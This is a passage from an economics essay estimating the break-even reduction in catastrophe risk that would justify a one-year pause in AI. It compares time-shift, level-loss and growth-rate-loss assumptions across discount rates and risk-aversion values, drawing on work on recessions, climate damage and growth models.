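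Some critics of a pause assume that the economy never catches up. Krier (2026), in remarks republished by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, praises an article about raising growth from 2% to 2.1% for one year. In the article's example, growth then returns to 2%, but income stays higher forever, and the gains add up to roughly a trillion dollars. Krier sees pausing AI the same way, as a loss that accumulates over time, and adds that it would prolong poverty and delay medical advances.

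The disagreement is about when the boom ends. A time shift assumes that the total growth AI can add is fixed, so a boom that starts a year late also ends a year late. If the boom instead ended on a fixed date, perhaps because some other resource ran short, the delayed economy would get 29 years of fast growth instead of 30, and people would remain 7.7% poorer for as long as humanity lasts.

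## What is the break-even if the economy stays poorer for ever?

If the boom starts a year late but still ends in year 30, the average person in the worked example consumes 75 times what an average American consumes now at the end of year 100, instead of 81 times. The difference is about $384,000 a year. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

Being 7.7% poorer costs each person 0.08 units of wellbeing a year, so a permanent loss of that size is worth 0.08/ρ when it begins. The gap opens gradually during year 1, as the extra growth fails to arrive, so the delay amounts to a stream of small permanent losses that begin at different moments of that year. Discounting each one back to today multiplies the total by (1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ, which is 0.99 at a 2% discount rate:

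**loss = 0.08(1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ²**

This comes to 3.96, or about eight months of life at today's standard of living. The value of everything after the waiting year, D, is 440.2 − 5.95 − 3.96, or 430.3. With a 10% risk of catastrophe:

r* = (0.9 × 3.96 − 0.1 × 5.95) / 430.3 = 0.0069

The delay therefore has to lower the risk by 0.69 percentage points, from 10% to 9.31%. That is three times the break-even of 0.23 points under a time shift, although the loss is only 2.2 times as large. The break-even grows by more than the loss because the waiting year has an expected benefit of about 0.6 in both cases, which offsets more than a third of the smaller loss but only a sixth of the larger one.

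At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the break-even is 0.90 percentage points, so a year of safety work would have to remove nine-tenths of the risk. The break-even falls to 0.46 points at a 20% risk and to zero at 40%. As before, once the risk passes about 20%, never launching is better than launching now or a year later.

### When the extra loss occurs

| Years from today | Wellbeing lost, time shift | Wellbeing lost, permanent level loss |
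|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 30–50 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 50–100 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 100–200 | 0 | 0.47 |
| After 200 | 0 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **1.79** | **3.96** |

The two assumptions give the same result for the first 30 years, so all of the extra loss comes after the boom. Discounting concentrates it in the decades just afterwards, and less than 2% of the total falls more than 200 years from now. A gap that eventually closed would therefore still matter. If the economy stayed 7.7% poorer until year 50 and then caught up at once, the break-even would be 0.38 points, rising to 0.58 if it caught up in year 100 instead. Without discounting, the loss would keep growing for as long as humanity lasted.

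The loss depends on how much growth AI would have added in the one missing year, not on how long the boom lasts. The result is therefore much more sensitive to the growth rate than under a time shift. The next table shows the break-even in percentage points at a 10% risk.

| Yearly growth with AI | Length of boom | Time shift | Permanent level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 30 years | 0.02 | 0.23 |
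| 10% | 30 years | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 15.4% | 30 years | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 30 years | 0.77 | 1.84 |
| 30% | Just under 9 years | 0.30 | 2.70 |

In the last row, AI delivers the same 11-fold gain as in the worked example, but much faster. Losing one year of such a short boom would leave people 24% poorer for good, and the break-even is nine times as high as under a time shift. If growth is explosive, the break-even therefore depends heavily on whether a boom that starts a year later would also end a year later.

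### A year behind or a fixed percentage poorer

While the boom lasts, there is no difference between being a year behind and being 7.7% poorer. Let A(t) be the number of times richer AI has made people by year t, compared with ordinary growth alone. During the boom A(t) = e^(0.08t), and after a one-year delay people have A(t − 1) instead:

A(t − 1) = e^(0.08(t − 1)) = e^(−0.08) · A(t) = 0.923 · A(t)

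The factor 0.923 is the same in every year. Under steady exponential growth, being a fixed number of years behind is therefore the same as being a fixed percentage poorer for ever.

A one-year time shift differs from a constant, permanent gap only when growth changes. At any date, the gap left by the shift equals the growth that AI added over the previous 12 months on the original path. The gap widens if that growth speeds up, narrows if it slows down, and disappears a year after it stops.

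If the boom never ended, a time shift would also cost exactly 3.96. The break-even would be 0.55 points instead of 0.69, because an endless boom makes the future more valuable, so removing each point of risk saves more.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same observation about the value of humanity's whole future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If that value grows exponentially, bringing progress forward makes every later moment better by the same proportion. He doubts that such growth could continue for very long, and thinks physical limits suggest that resources might eventually grow with the cube of time, as people spread through space. On a path like that, the gap left by a one-year delay would fade without any effort to catch up. A civilization one year behind would have 3% less after a century of spreading and 0.3% less after a thousand years.

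### Would the missing gain have arrived later anyway?

Ord tests whether a change is permanent by asking whether it would have happened later anyway. Saving something irreplaceable from destruction passes this test, but a scientific discovery usually doesn't, because someone else would eventually have made it. He applies the same reasoning to technological revolutions. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it first probably only brought it forward.

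A one-year delay would probably postpone most of what advanced AI might add to consumption rather than prevent it. Many companies in several countries are working on advanced AI, and a one-year halt would not erase what they know. For example, a drug that an AI system would have designed this year could still be designed next year.

The loss could be permanent if something ended the boom on a fixed date, whether or not AI was late. A shortage of some resource might do this, and so might an aging population, by leaving too few workers for the jobs that machines can't do. Even if the boom ran its full course, consumption could stay lower afterward if a temporary ban on AI turned into lasting restrictions on some of its profitable uses.

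Other things that happen on a fixed schedule would help the economy catch up. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If it pauses for a year at the start and then puts its usual share of the increased computing power into research, it finishes only about five months late by Gan's formula. This assumes that companies keep buying chips during the pause.

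### Do economies recover what they lose in a downturn?

Nobody has delayed a technology like AI and measured the result, but economists have studied other interruptions to growth. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found no significant rebound after financial crises, contrary to the traditional view that a recession is a dip below a steady trend, followed by a fast rebound. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) reports an average lasting loss of 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both struck together. It also extends the finding to recessions of every type, using data up to 2012. In this pattern, known as a permanent level loss, growth returns to its old rate but output does not return to its old trend.

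Later work challenged the methods more than the conclusion. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, showed that the standard estimates change a lot if the statistical model is slightly wrong. Their more robust method still gave a loss of about 10% after an average banking crisis, with little sign of recovery. The 2008 paper had found a partial rebound after civil wars, but Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, corrected how that paper classified the wars and found an average loss of 18%, larger than for any other crisis in the study.

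The United States seems to recover from recessions better than other countries do. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, describes research that found a substantial rebound after American recessions and a very small one elsewhere. In *Measuring Macroeconomic Stars*, a 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper, González-Astudillo, Laforte and Lepetit fitted models to American data from 1987 to 2024 and favored one in which downturns leave sizable losses that fade. At their central estimates, the remaining loss halves in a little over two years. However, a version with permanent losses forecast the data almost as well, so the evidence for fading is weak.

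All these studies have to compare actual output with what it would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe. One estimate in Cerra and colleagues' review puts output in 23 countries an average of 8.4% below the path that official bodies had forecast in 2007, before the global financial crisis. Other economists reply that American productivity growth had already slowed before the crisis, so some of the "lost" output would not have been produced anyway. The reviewers think this can't explain the shortfall in many other rich countries. Still, Cerra and Saxena found that people tend to be too optimistic about growth before financial crises. Any attempt to measure the cost of an AI delay against a forecast of 10% or 30% growth would have the same problem.

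### How much a deliberate delay resembles a downturn

The studies of downturns are of limited help in choosing between a time shift and a permanent level loss. Ordinary growth is roughly exponential, so a country that loses 10% of its output and then grows at its old rate of 2% is also about five years behind schedule. Under either assumption, it won't return to its old trend while growth stays steady. The studies are evidence against a quick catch-up driven by a backlog of chips and ideas, but they can't show whether a late AI boom would also end late.

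The causes also differ. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* traces permanent American losses from temporary shocks, which economists call hysteresis, to lower employment and investment. It finds that people stay out of work for a long time or stop looking, while output per worker barely changes. A delay of new AI models, by contrast, need not put anyone out of work and would mainly hold output per worker below what it could have been.

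Lost research is a closer parallel. Companies spend less on research and development during recessions, and Cerra and colleagues describe models in which this interrupts growth for a while and the economy never makes up the lost progress. One study in their review found more persistent losses in faster-growing countries, which have more growth to lose. A halt to frontier models would deliberately stop some of the research that drives growth, though the staff and computers could work on safety or serve existing customers. In the simplest of these models growth also has no end, so a year without research puts the economy a year behind for ever, and there is again no difference between the two assumptions.

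The pandemic shutdowns are perhaps the nearest thing to a deliberate pause, because governments closed much of the economy for safety and then let it reopen. The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) calls the recovery that followed the strongest from a global recession in more than six decades, but more than a quarter of emerging and developing economies still had lower incomes per person than before the pandemic. The chart site Voronoi compared the International Monetary Fund's April 2025 figures with pre-pandemic trends. By 2025 the United States was about 4 percentage points above its trend, the euro area 2.8 points below and China 7.4 points below. Energy prices and other later shocks explain some of these gaps, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the shutdowns.

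A late finish seems more likely than a fixed end date if the halt does end after a year, because most of the missing inventions could still be made. Giving the fixed end date a one-in-four chance puts the break-even at about 0.35 percentage points at a 10% risk. Yet some economies did worse after 2008 than either assumption allows. In the countries that suffered most, potential output continued to grow more slowly, and the gap was still widening years later.

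## What is the break-even if growth itself stays slower for ever?

Suppose a year's delay to AI slowed growth, as the 2008 crisis did in some countries, and growth never returned to its old rate. In the worked example, this means keeping the time shift and also subtracting 0.1 percentage points from growth in every year after the waiting year. The delayed economy then grows 9.9% a year for 30 years and 1.9% a year for ever after. The 0.1 points is an illustration, not an estimate. The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.

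The table shows how much poorer people are than they would have been with AI on schedule.

| End of year | Time shift | Permanent level loss | Time shift plus slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| 31 | none | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 100 | none | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| 500 | none | 7.7% | 39% |

Slower growth lowers consumption by only 0.9% after ten years, and the loss doesn't reach 7.7% until year 81. By year 500 people consume 39% less than they would have, but that is still about 147,000 times as much as the average American consumes now, instead of 243,000 times.

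### The added loss

With log utility, growing 0.1 points more slowly for a year lowers wellbeing by 0.001 in every later year. Adding up these permanent losses, one for each year, gives 0.001/ρ², just as ordinary growth of 0.02 a year gave 0.02/ρ². The first begins only after the waiting year, which multiplies the total by e^(−ρ):

**added loss = 0.001 · e^(−ρ)/ρ²**

At a 2% discount rate this is 2.45. Adding the 1.79 lost to the time shift gives 4.24, and D, the value of everything after the waiting year, falls to 430.1. With a 10% risk of catastrophe:

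r* = (0.9 × 4.24 − 0.1 × 5.95) / 430.1 = 0.0075

The delay must therefore lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.69 points needed under a permanent level loss. At a 1% risk the break-even is 0.96 points, so the year of safety work would have to remove almost the whole risk. At a 20% risk the break-even falls to 0.51 points.

Most of this is due to how long the slowdown lasts. Losing a tenth of a percentage point of growth for one year, the size of change in Krier's example, lowers wellbeing by about 0.05 units, while losing it every year causes a reduction 50 times as large. Half of the added loss comes after about year 85.

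### What happens at very low discount rates

As the discount rate ρ approaches zero, the three assumptions about lost growth give very different answers. The loss from a time shift never exceeds 2.4, and a permanent level loss grows in proportion to 1/ρ. The value of the future grows faster than either, in proportion to 1/ρ², because ordinary growth keeps adding to wellbeing for ever. Both losses therefore become a negligible share of that value, and both break-evens fall towards zero.

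The loss from slower growth also rises with 1/ρ², so it keeps pace with the value of the future. For small ρ, the future is worth about 0.02/ρ² and the added loss is about 0.001/ρ². The share lost tends to 0.001/0.02, or 5%, which is simply the 0.1 points of missing growth divided by the ordinary 2%. In the distant future nearly all wellbeing comes from accumulated growth, and a twentieth of that growth is missing. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the break-even tends to

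r* = 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points. The delay would have to remove nearly half the risk. If the risk were below 5%, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI completely safe.

This limit requires growth that never ends. After 10,000 years of it, people would consume about 10^88 times as much as now, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Suppose instead that consumption stops rising at the level the on-schedule economy reaches in year 500. The slower economy reaches that level 26 years later. Even without discounting, the total loss is about 133 units, or 22 years of life at today's standard. If humanity lasted long enough afterward, that loss would be a negligible share of its future, and the break-even would again fall towards zero.

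### Can one missed year slow growth for ever?

Economists disagree about what sets the growth rate in the long run. In the first models of growth through research, which Paul Romer and others published around 1990, a given number of researchers raises productivity by the same percentage every year, so a country that permanently puts more people into research grows faster for ever. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that growth should then have sped up during the 20th century, as the population and the number of researchers rose, but it did not.

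In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) had already proposed an alternative, now known as semi-endogenous growth. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so keeping productivity growth steady takes ever more researchers. Long-run growth then depends on how fast research effort grows, and ultimately on population growth. A permanently larger share of people in research makes everyone richer but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

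A simple version of the model shows what a missed year would do. Let A be the stock of ideas, R the research effort, and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

In Romer's case, β is zero and each year's research adds a fixed percentage to A, so a missed year leaves A permanently lower by one year's growth, and then growth resumes at its old rate. If β is above zero, the equation implies that A^β rises each year by β times that year's research. A missed year takes a fixed amount off A^β, which becomes a smaller share of A^β as it grows. The easier ideas are still there to be found, so the economy slowly catches up.

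| | Research stops for one year | Research stays 5% lower for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0) | Permanent level loss | Permanent growth-rate loss |
| Ideas get harder to find (β above 0) | The gap slowly closes | Permanent level loss |

So a single missed year doesn't slow growth for ever in either model. For that to happen, the delay would have to have a permanent effect, such as continued restrictions on research or a smaller AI field, and ideas would have to be no harder to find than before. The 5% in the table is the permanent cut in research that would lower growth from 2% to 1.9% in Romer's model. In Jones's later work, income rises with the cube root of the number of researchers, so the same cut would make people only 1.7% poorer. Even if all of that loss came immediately after the waiting year, the break-even at a 10% risk would be 0.41 points instead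 of 0.75.

The evidence favors the second row. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reviews work by Bloom and colleagues showing that American productivity growth has been stable or falling while research effort has grown enormously. By the end of their data, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. They found ideas getting harder to find in essentially every case they studied, with a β of about 0.2 for chips, 3 for the whole economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. If productivity grows 1% a year, the gap left by a missed year of research takes about 23 years to halve when β is 3 and about 350 years when β is 0.2.

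In some later models, policy can again affect long-run growth. A larger population develops more kinds of product, which spreads researchers more thinly, so growth doesn't accelerate as the population grows but still depends on the share of people in research. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to the population. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In a model of this general kind in *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies* (Segerstrom, 1998), a permanent increase in research subsidies lowers long-run growth for a wide range of parameter values.

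A temporary change in growth can last long enough to look permanent. Jones (2021) attributes more than 80% of American growth per person since 1950 to changes that cannot continue for ever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. He also calculates that growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2. In simulations of another semi-endogenous model, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) raises the saving rate from 30% to 40%. One of the model's growth rates rises by as much as 1.03 points within ten periods, but the long-run effect is zero.

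AI could weaken the argument against a permanent loss of growth. Jones notes that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas. Research effort would then grow with the supply of machines instead of the population, and governments can control chip production much more than birth rates. A one-year halt wouldn't permanently change how fast the supply of machines grows, but a permanent limit on that supply might.

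### The same dispute in climate economics

Climate economists have argued for more than a decade about whether warming lowers output or its growth rate. If one hot year spoils 1% of the harvest, growth is a percentage point lower that year and a point higher the next, when the harvest recovers. If the heat instead prevents investment or innovation that would have raised productivity, growth falls by a point and there is no rebound. Researchers can therefore check for a lasting loss by adding up the effects on growth in the hot year and the years that follow. The sum is zero if output has recovered and negative if it has not.

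Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied this test to 125 countries in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012). A year that was 1°C hotter lowered growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points, with no robust effect in rich ones. When they included temperatures from the previous ten years, the effects still added up to −1.2 points, which suggests lasting damage. Adding rainfall shrank the total effect to −0.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

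Over a century, the two readings give very different results. If a permanent 1°C of warming lowers a poor country's output by 1.3%, the country is 1.3% poorer in a hundred years. If the warming lowers growth by 1.3 percentage points a year for ever, the country is 73% poorer by then. Dell and colleagues give a reason to doubt such a projection. At that rate, a temperature difference between countries would produce the whole income gap now associated with it in only seven years. Hot countries have been hot for much longer than that, so adaptation or some kind of catching up must have offset most of the effect.

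Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, estimated 800 versions of the relationship and tested how well each predicted data they had held back. Among the best performers, models in which temperature affects growth gave a 95% range for world GDP in 2100 from an 84% loss to a 359% gain. For models in which it affects only the level of output, the range was from an 8.5% loss to a 1.8% gain. Neither kind predicted clearly better than the other, and models without temperature predicted about as well. Newell and colleagues still lean towards a level effect, because growth tends to rebound after a hot year. They also see a rebound in the results of Dell and colleagues, although it is partial and statistically weak.

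*How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) most clearly isolates the effect of assuming that growth stays slower for ever. By 2099, warming reduces sub-Saharan Africa's output by 5% if each year's heat affects only that year's output, by 21% if it slows growth for a while, and by 88% if it slows growth permanently.

### Why the data can't settle it

Temperature explains less than 1% of the variation in growth that Newell and colleagues studied, and a 30-year slowdown looks much like a permanent one in 50 years of data. Nath and colleagues simulated an economy in which heat affected output only briefly. They found that a standard method that ignored previous years' temperatures and growth would wrongly show an effect on growth.

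The effect of an AI delay would be even harder to assess, because the delay would happen once and perhaps everywhere at the same time. Suppose a country's annual growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, and good and bad years come at random. Even if economists knew what average growth would have been without the delay, they would need about 1,600 years of data to detect a loss of 0.1 points with the usual statistical confidence.

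Other evidence has moved many climate economists towards a middle position, that warming slows growth for a time but not permanently. Nath and colleagues show that countries differ persistently in how productive they are but rarely in how fast their productivity grows, probably because technology spreads across borders. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies increasingly find persistent but temporary effects on growth. With the same climate and economic inputs, the studies of this type estimate that the United States would lose between 0.4% and 3.4% of GDP in 2100. *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) also finds such slowdowns, in both rich and poor countries.

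The size of the damage is still disputed. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates that 1°C of global warming lowers world GDP by more than 20% in the long run, so damage can be very large without slowing growth for ever.

The spread of technology is good evidence that a country which delayed AI alone would not grow more slowly for ever, because it could adopt what others had invented. It is much weaker evidence that growth would recover after a worldwide delay, which would hold back the technological frontier. Nath and colleagues allow for warming to slow the frontier permanently, which adds almost one percentage point to their projected losses by the end of the century, but they caution that they have no direct evidence of warming's effect on innovation.

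In the worked example, a slowdown that eventually ended would lower the break-even less than one might expect. The next table again uses a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 2% discount rate. When the slowdown ends, growth returns to its old rate, but people never catch up to where they would have been without it.

| How long growth stays 0.1 points lower | Break-even r*, percentage points |
|---|---|
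| Not at all (time shift only) | 0.23 |
| 10 years | 0.33 |
| 30 years | 0.47 |
| 100 years | 0.68 |
| For ever | 0.75 |

At this discount rate, a century of slower growth is nearly as bad as an endless slowdown. As the discount rate approaches zero, the break-even falls towards zero if the slowdown ends after 100 years, but rises towards 4.7 points if it never ends.

A permanent slowdown seems unlikely if the halt actually ends after a year, because it would require both lasting damage to research and a theory of growth that fits the evidence poorly. At a 2% discount rate, a 10% chance of a permanent slowdown would raise the break-even only from 0.23 to 0.29 points. But with almost no discounting, the same 10% chance would account for nearly all of the delay's cost and put the break-even at about 0.45 points.

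## How far do discount rates and the value of extra wealth change the result?

The worked example has mostly used a discount rate of 2%. The table below gives the break-even, in percentage points, at other discount rates and a 10% risk of catastrophe. As before, the permanent growth-rate loss is a time shift followed by growth that stays 0.1 points lower forever. Figures in this section are original calculations unless attributed to a source.

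| Discount rate (ρ) | Value of the future (V) | Time shift | Permanent level loss | Permanent growth-rate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 197 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2% | 440 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1.5% | 618 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1,007 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0.5% | 2,446 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1.55 |
| 0.1% | 28,364 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 3.3 |

Caring more about the distant future can therefore count for or against a delay. Someone who barely discounts the future should accept a delay for a tiny gain in safety if the economy later catches up, but should demand a very large gain if growth stays slower.

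At a 4% discount rate, the delay reduces wellbeing by 1.4 units under a time shift and by about 2.0 units under either permanent loss. The results are close because the assumptions differ mostly in what happens after year 30, and at this rate only 30% of the total weight falls after year 30 and 2% after year 100.

At a discount rate of 0.1%, 97% of the weight falls after year 30, and more than a third is over a thousand years away. The expected loss from the delay is now 2.4 units under a time shift, 80 under a permanent level loss and about 1,000 under a permanent growth-rate loss. The waiting year's expected benefit of 0.6 units widens the relative gap further, because it offsets more than a quarter of the time-shift loss but almost none of the growth-rate loss. The highest break-even is therefore about 600 times the lowest.

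The break-even risk reduction for a permanent level loss barely changes as the discount rate falls from 4% to 0.5%, because the loss and V grow at similar rates until ordinary growth accounts for most of V.

### Reasons for discounting wellbeing

HM Treasury discounts future wellbeing for impatience and for the risk of unforeseen disasters. Few people would dispute that a disaster could prevent future benefits. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year from causes unrelated to AI, a benefit next year is worth 0.1% less than the same benefit now. A constant background risk that AI doesn't change therefore has the same effect on the calculation as a higher discount rate.

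Economists call this impatience pure time preference, and it is much more controversial. At 2% a year, a year of life 500 years from now counts for about 1/22,000 as much as a year today, even though the person living it will enjoy it just as much. CETEx, a research center at the London School of Economics, recommends a rate of zero in *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, because any higher rate favors present generations over future ones in a way that is hard to justify morally.

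Freeman and Groom discuss the opposing arguments in the longer volume of their review, *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*. People may have stronger duties to those close to them, such as their own children, than to strangers in the distant future. Counting every later generation equally could also require enormous sacrifices from the earliest ones, since so many people may come after them. Freeman and Groom think these arguments support a modest positive rate and recommend 0.5%.

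Experts are divided too. In a 2018 survey of economists that the *Technical Annexes* describe, the median recommendation for pure time preference was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. In a later survey of philosophers, the median was zero but the mean was 0.9%, so quite a few must accept some discounting. Economists who estimate the rate from interest rates and saving usually get 1–1.5%. But people save for their own retirement and families, so their saving is weak evidence of how a government should weigh the lives of strangers.

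### The rates that governments and climate economists use

The British government's discount rate for effects on life and health starts at 1.5%. HM Treasury lowers it to about 1.3% after 30 years and 1.1% after 75, because the right rate that far ahead is uncertain. If the 1.1% rate then continued forever, the worked example's break-even would be 0.15 points under a time shift and 0.66 points under a permanent level loss, close to the results for a constant 1% rate.

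One percentage point of the Treasury's 1.5% is for unforeseen disasters. According to Freeman and Groom, that point combines the risk of extinction with individual deaths and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. The Treasury doesn't mean that extinction alone has a 1% chance of happening each year, which would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Only the risk of extinction belongs in this calculation, so 1.5% is probably too high.

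The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He rejected pure time preference and included only the chance of human extinction, which at 0.1% a year comes to about 10% a century. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% because he wanted the interest rates in his model to match market rates. In the worked example, the break-even under a time shift is 0.005 points at Stern's rate and 0.19 points at Nordhaus's.

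The Treasury has partly adopted Stern's view in its guidance. For projects that last more than 50 years, it tells officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. Freeman and Groom would drop this second calculation and have officials report the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period instead, so ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately.

If we keep 0.5% for pure time preference and add Stern's 0.1% for extinction, the discount rate is 0.6%, near the table's 0.5% row. The 2% in the worked example is therefore rather high for this debate. A lower rate would make a delay easier to justify under a time shift, but harder if growth stayed slower permanently.

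### Why rates on money are higher

Discount rates on money look very different. Stern's came to about 1.4% a year and Nordhaus's to about 5.5%, because both men added an allowance for rising incomes. The usual formula is

rate on money = ρ + γ × growth rate of consumption

where γ is the risk-aversion coefficient. Stern used a γ of 1 and expected growth of about 1.3%. Nordhaus used a γ of 2 and expected growth of about 2%, so most of the gap between them came from this term and not from their views about future generations.

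Standard discount rates for money would be badly wrong in an AI boom. In year 30 of the worked example, the delay costs the average American about $95,000. At the Treasury's 3.5% rate, that loss has a present value of about $33,000. But that rate assumes growth of 2% a year. With 10% growth, the same formula gives a rate of 11.5%, and the present value falls to about $3,000. Discounting wellbeing directly avoids this mistake.

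### When extra wealth loses value faster

Log utility may still overstate what the lost growth is worth. With a γ of 2 instead of 1, wellbeing becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

A year at today's standard of living is still worth 6, but even infinite wealth can't raise a year's value above 7, which would mean life could never be more than 17% better than it is for the average American now.

The next table uses a 2% discount rate and a 3% risk of catastrophe. At a γ of 2, the boom isn't worth a 10% risk, so a lower risk makes the comparison fairer. The third column shows the highest risk at which launching on schedule is better than never launching.

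| γ | Most a year can be worth | Highest risk worth taking | Time shift | Permanent level loss | Permanent growth-rate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | No limit | 20% | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 10 | 13% | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 9% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 7 | 5% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Raising γ from 1 (log utility) to 2 cuts the break-even by almost two-thirds under a time shift and by more than four-fifths under either permanent loss. Whether the loss is permanent then hardly matters. When people have just become 20 times as rich as today, being 7.7% poorer lowers their wellbeing by 0.08 units a year with a γ of 1, but by only 0.004 with a γ of 2. A gap that never closes therefore adds 2.2 units to the loss with a γ of 1 and 0.06 with a γ of 2.

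The remaining loss falls mostly on people in the near future, who are not yet much richer than people today. With a γ of 2, about 70% of the loss from a time shift occurs in the first ten years, compared with 39% under log utility.

A higher γ also greatly reduces the effect of the discount rate. At a 3% risk and a discount rate of 0.1%, the break-even with log utility ranges from 0.007 points under a time shift to 3.5 points under a permanent growth-rate loss. With a γ of 2, all three results are about 0.01 points, because people are already close to the ceiling on utility and slower growth can't reduce theirs much, however long it lasts.

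The *Technical Annexes* compare several ways of estimating γ for Britain. The estimates are 1.3 from surveys of life satisfaction, about 1.6 from people's spending over time, 2.2 from the insurance they buy, and about 1.5 from progressive taxes, assuming those taxes are meant to impose an equal sacrifice on everyone. Pooling British estimates gives about 1.5. The recommended value of 1.25 is a compromise between that figure and the views of experts, many of whom favor 1.

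Of these methods, the one based on life satisfaction measures wellbeing most directly, and its estimate can't rule out log utility. Insurance decisions reflect many other things, including how well people understand the contracts. The evidence therefore makes a γ between 1 and 1.5 more plausible than 2. But all of it comes from people with ordinary incomes, and the ceiling depends on how wellbeing changes at much higher incomes. If new kinds of goods made great wealth much more useful than it is now, even log utility could understate the loss.

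The philosophers in the later survey also chose a discount rate and a γ together for a climate model. Their median choice was a discount rate of 0.075% and a γ of 1.25. At a 3% risk, this pair gives break-evens of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 points, all far below the corresponding results for log utility with a 2% discount rate.

### A faster surge

AI might also make people rich much sooner than in the worked example. If consumption grows 30% a year for ten years and 2% afterward, people become 20 times as rich as today within ten years instead of 30.

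With log utility, a 2% discount rate and a 10% risk, the break-even is 0.36 percentage points under a time shift and 2.6 under a permanent level loss. Both are close to the earlier results for a surge of just under nine years. As before, the permanent loss gives the higher break-even because the delay leaves people 24% poorer for ever, rather than for about a decade.

The cost again depends on how much rich people value more wealth. At a 3% risk, the cost under log utility (γ = 1) is 0.48 points for a time shift and 2.9 points for a permanent level loss. With a γ of 2, it is 0.18 and 0.28 points. Anyone who thinks a delay would cost too much because AI will soon make everyone extremely rich therefore has to argue that wealth will surge very fast, that people will never make up the loss, and that γ is close to 1.

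### How much risk AI is worth in Jones's models

Economists have mostly studied a different question: how much risk would justify having advanced AI at all? In the simpler model by Jones, where people choose how long to run a dangerous AI, each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability δ of extinction. They should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a life-year, measured in years of consumption. Another year of use makes people richer by a fraction g of their consumption, and it costs them, on average, a fraction δ of lives worth v(c) each. As they get richer, v(c) rises until the cost catches up with the gain. The discount rate drops out, because all the growth and all the danger in this model arrive at once, so discounting shrinks both sides equally.

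With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six now. Consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point under log utility, but only by 57% with a γ of 2 and 27% with a γ of 3. The acceptable total risk therefore falls from 33% under log utility to 4% with a γ of 2 and 2% with a γ of 3. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold (growth divided by yearly risk, or g/δ) is five, which is below today's value of six, so nobody should switch the AI on at any of these values of γ.

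Jones's other model compares launching AI with never launching it. This model is closer to the worked example because the danger comes once, at the launch. The table gives the highest risk at which launching would be justified. A "singularity" here means consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
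|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1, the prospect of infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1. The objection is fair when log utility (γ = 1) is applied to infinite wealth, but weaker in the worked example, where people become only 20 times as rich during the boom.

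Longer lives matter so much in the table because no ceiling applies to them. Jones assumes a 1% yearly death rate and discounts by another 1%, so each year counts 2% less than the year before. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which raises the expected discounted years of life by a third. That would justify accepting a 25% risk of catastrophe even if nobody became richer.

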